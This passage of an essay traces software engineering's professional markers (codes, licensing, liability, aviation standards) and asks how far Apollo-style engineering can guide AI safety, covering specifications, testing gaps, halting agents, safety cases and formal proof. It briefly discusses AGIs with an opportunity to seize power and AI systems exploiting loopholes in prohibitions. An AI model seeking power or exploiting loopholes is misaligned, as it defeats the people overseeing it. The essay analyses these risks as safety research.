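Degrees were one of the easier markers of a profession to achieve. The Rochester Institute of Technology started the first undergraduate programme in software engineering in the United States in 1996, and ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, approved its first software engineering programmes in 2003. But employers do not generally require such a degree, and many developers studied computer science or another subject, or taught themselves.

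The IEEE Computer Society, part of the main professional association for electrical engineers, has published a *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* since the early 2000s. The fourth edition, from 2024, divides the subject into 18 areas, including requirements, testing and security. The guide shows that the field can agree on a list of topics, but it is weaker evidence of the kind of science Shaw had in mind, because much of its content is accepted practice. ACM withdrew from the work in 2000, partly because it feared the guide would become the basis for licensing.

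### A code of ethics and an experiment

By 1999, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had both approved a joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests, and they should report dangers to the appropriate people. ACM also has a separate general code for its members, which it revised in 2018. It can expel a member who breaks that code, but people don't need to belong to ACM to write software.

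*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. The researchers told one group to consider the ACM code when deciding, and observed no effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

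The result counts against the idea that showing developers a code will improve their choices. But the participants judged imaginary cases, with no manager pressing them to ship a product and no job at risk. A study of 168 people could also have missed a small effect.

The philosopher Michael Davis had already given a different account of how codes work, in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). He discussed Robert Lund, an engineering manager who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 until a superior told him to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Davis argued that a code is an agreement among members of a profession. An engineer who refuses a dangerous request can expect other engineers to refuse it too, so the employer gains little by replacing her. McNamara and colleagues did not test this mechanism, which depends on institutions rather than on one person's memory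 of the code. But software has few such institutions, so an employer whose developer cites the code can usually hire another who has never agreed to it.

### Licensing

A licence could give a code that force, because a licensed engineer who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. Supporters, including the computer scientist David Parnas, argued that the public deserved the same protection from incompetent software engineers as from incompetent bridge designers.

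ACM's council opposed licensing in 1999, calling it premature and doubting that it would make software more reliable. If experts did not yet agree on which practices produced safe software, an exam could not reliably identify who could produce it, and a licence might give the public false confidence. Some opponents cared a great deal about safety, including Nancy Leveson, who studied accidents involving software and argued that licensing was the wrong remedy.

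Supporters nevertheless got a national exam in 2013, when the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the US professional engineering exams, first offered one in software engineering. The council gave the exam five times, to 81 candidates in total, then announced in 2018 that it would withdraw it after April 2019. For comparison, Misa cites an official count of 4.6 million US computer jobs in 2019.

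Most developers had little reason to sit the exam, because few employers asked for the licence and many states exempt engineers who work on their own company's products. The low numbers are therefore not evidence that ACM was right about safety.

### Legal liability

Product liability law puts pressure on companies instead of individual engineers. The EU's original directive of 1985 made producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but left unclear whether software was a product. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a device or through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

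If an app miscalculates an insulin dose and a patient is injured, the patient must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company can also be liable for failing to supply a security update the product needed to stay safe.

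The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover a fault that only costs a business a day's sales. Unless a member state removes the defence, companies can also defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive gives companies a reason to keep evidence of careful work, but it doesn't specify how to do that work.

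### Safety standards

Standards for safety-critical software are more specific. In a 1992 lecture that Misa describes, Leveson compared software with the high-pressure steam engine, whose exploding boilers eventually led engineers to write uniform codes. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers had removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software. Its massive overdoses killed four people between 1985 and 1987. She also contrasted two nuclear plants. Ontario Hydro used about 6,000 lines of code for a shutdown system, few enough to verify. Britain's Sizewell B used 100,000 lines for both control and shutdown, which she thought were too many for sophisticated verification.

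Aviation has gone furthest towards a code of the kind Leveson wanted. Since 2011 its main software standard has been DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. Compliance is optional, but the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way of meeting the rules, and a manufacturer that uses another method must persuade the regulator that the method is adequate.

The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of which require an independent check. Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, and Level E has none. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

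Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program reverses the engines' thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

Like Hamilton's methods, the standard checks software against requirements that may themselves be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The code did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unintended activation in normal flight two steps below catastrophic, partly because Boeing assumed pilots would respond quickly.

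Even so, an airliner's manufacturer has to show a regulator its evidence before the aircraft can carry passengers. Regulators of medical devices and railways also demand evidence about software. Most other software doesn't have to pass this kind of review. Its developers can use the same methods, and many review code and run automated tests, but they usually decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

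## How far can the Apollo example guide AI safety engineering?

Few AI safety writers, if any, argue from Hamilton by name. They are more likely to cite the Apollo missions as a whole, or engineering in general. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute, cited Apollo at a 2026 symposium, recorded in Pioneers of AI's *What it means to be raised by AI*. He said that outsiders sometimes call talk about what could go wrong "doomerism", but people at MIT call it safety engineering. He argued that Apollo 11 succeeded because NASA "very systematically thought through everything that could go wrong".

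The program alarms don't fit Tegmark's account. Nobody had worked out what the rendezvous radar would do to the landing program, and the restarts worked even though nobody knew the cause of the alarms. Apollo is better evidence for preparing to recover from unforeseen failures than for trying to list every possible failure, as a developer who took Tegmark literally would do.

Foresight Institute's *AI and space travel*, an undated blog post, comes closer to that lesson. It credits the landing to "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps doing its essential work when something goes wrong, and treats the Apollo computer as an early step towards robust AI. It quotes Eyles at length but does not mention Hamilton.

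### The case for borrowing from other fields

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) says that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined the term "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" for this kind of work in 2010, with "AI Safety" as the short form. (The second author, supposedly a Microsoft employee, is presumably a joke.) Like Hamilton, Yampolskiy could vouch only for the uses he knew of, and a footnote cites a 1995 article on whether "safe AI" was possible.

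Yampolskiy wanted AI safety engineering to take methods from cybersecurity and software engineering. He expected modular development and testing to carry over, but not beta testing, in which users try nearly finished software and report problems. With a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, the first serious problem might leave nobody able to fix it. He also held that every security system eventually fails. Engineers in other fields can accept this because they aim for a tolerable rate of failure, but Yampolskiy thought AI safety needed no failures at all, which he called unachievable. By his reasoning, borrowed methods could only postpone a catastrophe.

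Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was more hopeful. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. He meant the people most worried about AI causing a catastrophe, and counted himself among them. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in the field wanted to write a specification. He imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for different uses. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with him, quotes both posts in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

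Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wanted AI safety to borrow from system safety in particular. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, which had 96 contributing experts and concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe used Nancy Leveson's definition of system safety as managing hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. Under this definition, a hazard can come from managers' attitudes or operators' psychology as well as from software. Dobbe noted that the report called for system safety approaches but left them out of its executive summary.

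He also separated reliability from safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an American healthcare system that used machine learning to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

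Achiam would have a developer write down what the model should do, and Dobbe would add finding out who will use the model, who can overrule it and what the company rewards. The Apollo record gives Dobbe's approach more support, because most of the five steps Cherry proposed after the alarms were ways to get hardware and software staff to share what they knew with each other.

### When nobody can write the specification

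Byrnes spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert on their methods, but he says they knew exactly what each part was supposed to do. For a sensor, for example, they specified how often it had to report a quantity, how much noise was allowed, and at what temperatures it had to work. They also had a model that predicted the whole system's performance from the tolerances of its components. Their tests produced many measurements to compare with the predictions, because a pass-or-fail result could hide something the model had left out.

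Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have written a specification for Bezos's work in 1994, because the modern cloud computing business that Amazon later built did not exist even as an idea. The AGI would be valuable because it would do things that no one had thought of yet, which is also why nobody could specify its work.

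Byrnes still considers engineering relevant. The probe's instrument worked the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, although its builders could not test it there. The first AGIs with a real opportunity to seize power would also have to behave well without having been tested in that situation, and Byrnes considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for achieving that. He supposes that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write such a specification or test against it.

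One reply is that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do. One reader pointed Byrnes to Leveson's methods, which begin with unacceptable outcomes and work back to the conditions that allow them. For example, if lightning must never strike a machine, its designers try to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that an AGI that follows only the letter of its prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that follows their spirit would need only "Don't do bad things."

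The second half of that argument is too hasty. A well-meaning new employee still needs to learn the company's rules, and as another reader noted, AI companies already write long specifications of how a chatbot should answer questions about topics such as medicine or weapons. Byrnes's main point still stands, because a specification can inform a cooperative model but cannot show that the model is cooperative. This matters more as developers give AI systems longer and vaguer tasks.

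### Known jobs and learned behaviour

Cherry could reason from a single 1201 alarm to its cause because only three kinds of landing job used a VAC area, and his programmers had written all of them. Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour themselves. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can read those numbers and list what the model will do.

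In the keynote lecture *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Mary Shaw (2026) describes the results of generative AI as "probably approximately correct", a phrase she takes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Suppose a model handles 990 of 1,000 sampled insurance claims properly. A tester can estimate how often it will fail on similar claims, but can't tell which ones it will get wrong. If next year's claims are of a different kind, even the estimate may not hold. An Apollo programmer could follow a particular case through the program listing.

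### Stopping an agent halfway

After a restart, the Apollo computer resumed vital programs from recorded safe points. An operator can halt an AI agent in the middle of a task, but resuming the task safely is harder.

A halt prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* makes this point about AI agents, which edit databases, send emails and make payments. People may not notice an agent's mistakes for hours or days. Suppose somebody halts an agent after it has paid 40 of 100 invoices. If it starts again from the top, it pays those 40 suppliers twice, the same kind of error that Eyles's waypoints prevented. Programmers can prevent this one too, by having the agent record each payment so that a restart can't repeat it. They have no similar remedy once the agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person.

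Apollo's restarts also benefited from running a program that did what its designers wanted. They discarded stale copies of SERVICER and ran a fresh one. But an AI agent that goes wrong because of something it learned in training will still have that tendency after being restarted from a safe point.

### Margins and simulations

Before Apollo 11, Cherry's team knew that the landing program had about 10 percent of the computer's time to spare. The radar took more than that, but engineers could later compare the two figures because both were shares of computer time. AI developers have no comparable unit for how far a model is from being dangerous. According to Dobbe, the International AI Safety Report found that the capabilities of general-purpose AI are hard to estimate reliably, and that the best methods of managing risk lack the quantitative estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical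 fields.

Developers could look for the limit gradually by testing each slightly stronger model before building the next. Byrnes compares this to worrying that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and testing one at a tenth of the planned yield, then two tenths. The comparison works only if the danger appears past a threshold. If harm grows steadily with capability, small steps give warning. A developer may not know in advance which kind of danger it faces.

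The laboratory's simulator missed the overload because it never sent the false radar pulses. AI tests have a similar weakness. The International AI Safety Report, as Dobbe quotes it, concluded that they often miss hazards "because test conditions differ from the real world". Byrnes gives the example of a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and hopeless at high speed in cold rain. Testing it for longer on the same track would not reveal the problem.

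Grumman's engineers reproduced the Apollo fault within weeks, once they knew which signal to feed in. AI evaluators can likewise add a condition to their tests after it has caused a problem. To find the problem beforehand, they need either to make a good guess about the conditions of use or to understand the model well enough to predict its behavior in new conditions. Byrnes thinks only that kind of understanding will be enough for AGI, and that nobody is close to having it.

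### A failure without an alarm

Houston learned from a 1202 alarm within seconds that the computer had run out of core sets. The healthcare system that Kroll and colleagues describe raised no alarm, because nothing in it had broken down. It predicted costs, as its developers had designed it to. To see the error, somebody would have to compare its predictions with how ill the patients were.

Snover (2026), in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, points out that AI models are often confident when they should be uncertain, and the reverse. Developers who used a model's confidence as a warning would therefore get both false alarms and missed problems, and alarms that unreliable would not have helped Houston much.

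Some Apollo failures were also hard to notice. Tillman found the throttle swings only by reviewing the telemetry after two landings. AI developers can review their own records in the same way, provided they keep good ones and know what to compare them with, but they may find it harder to explain what they discover. Klumpp could calculate what caused the throttle swings, whereas AI developers lack an understanding of how their models operate, according to Dobbe's summary of the International AI Safety Report.

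### Safety cases and outside checks

AI developers could also borrow the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one requires developers to give reasons that others can challenge. But a safety case cannot be stronger than its evidence, which for an AI model would include tests that may not match real conditions.

In aviation, a regulator can challenge the safety argument for an aircraft and keep it from flying. Tegmark wants a similar check for AI, with outside experts testing each potentially dangerous system before release. He argues that companies would then remove hazards in advance, for example by leaving advanced virology out of the training data for public models.

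Kroll and colleagues warn that audits and documentation can become rituals that companies perform without knowing whether they reduce risk. A regulator could guard against this by asking auditors to report the hazards they found and got corrected, as well as the procedures the company followed.

### What proof can now do

Hamilton's preventative paradigm, in which the way people define a system keeps most errors out, has become much more practical for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it found. Specialists had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system. Hamilton had blamed the slow adoption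 of her methods on the cost of retraining programmers, but in this project Claude did the specialised work.

One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary tests try only some of those inputs. The proof does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

These methods could prove a great deal about the software that runs an AI model, but not that the model's goals are safe. The software repeatedly multiplies the model's weights by its inputs. A perfect proof would establish that the computer multiplied correctly, but it would hold equally for a helpful model and a malicious one, because the two differ in their weights, which the software treats as data.

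Shaw gives an example of a failure that came from checking the code but not the data. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company had validated its last code release in February, and that code had run without trouble for months.

Verifying the weights as well would not be enough, because somebody would first have to state the property to prove. "Has safe goals" has no exact meaning, unlike a program property such as "never reads outside its own memory." Shaw cautions engineers against assuming that a formal specification can capture everything they care about.

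Engineers can still use proof to limit what an unproven component can do. In *Nautilus*, Dunietz described a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Nobody had verified line by line the routines that recommend a climb or descent, but researchers had proved that the routines would not cause a collision as long as they gave certain advice, such as a steep climb, only under particular conditions.

### Can engineers constrain a component nobody understands?

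Many engineers would say this is their ordinary work. Snover argues that only a system can be safe or unsafe, and that an AI model is a component. A hard disk that will certainly fail one day is dangerous if it holds the only copy of a hospital's records, but harmless if it holds one of several copies. If a program can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", the reasoning inside its model doesn't matter much. But a system that uses the same model to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room, with no doctor to check them, is unsafe.

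Snover advises engineers to measure how a component fails, decide whether those failures matter in the particular use, detect them and have a fallback. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can use AI safely without understanding it fully. He concedes that AI has no equivalent of a disk's specification sheet, and that engineers cannot yet tell when a model is about to make something up.

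The method works best when designers can keep the outputs narrow, but companies are paying for systems with a wide range of outputs. An agent that writes software or runs a business needs many possible actions, and each is harder to constrain than a judgment about a sausage. Limits on outputs also do nothing about poor work that stays within them.

Redundancy is another possibility. A reader of Byrnes's article suggested that if 99.9 percent of a data centre's AIs behaved well, engineers could treat the problem as building a reliable system from unreliable parts. But a thousand copies of one model may all fail on the same input. Snover's own warning about disks applies here: two data centres give little protection if both are in Miami when a hurricane arrives. Using differently trained models would help to the extent that their faults differ.

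Engineers can also leave a component out. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson urged the designers of future nuclear command systems to resist "sexy, new, and untrustworthy engineering techniques", but feared that they would not. The warning seems to apply to AI models whose failures nobody can yet measure.
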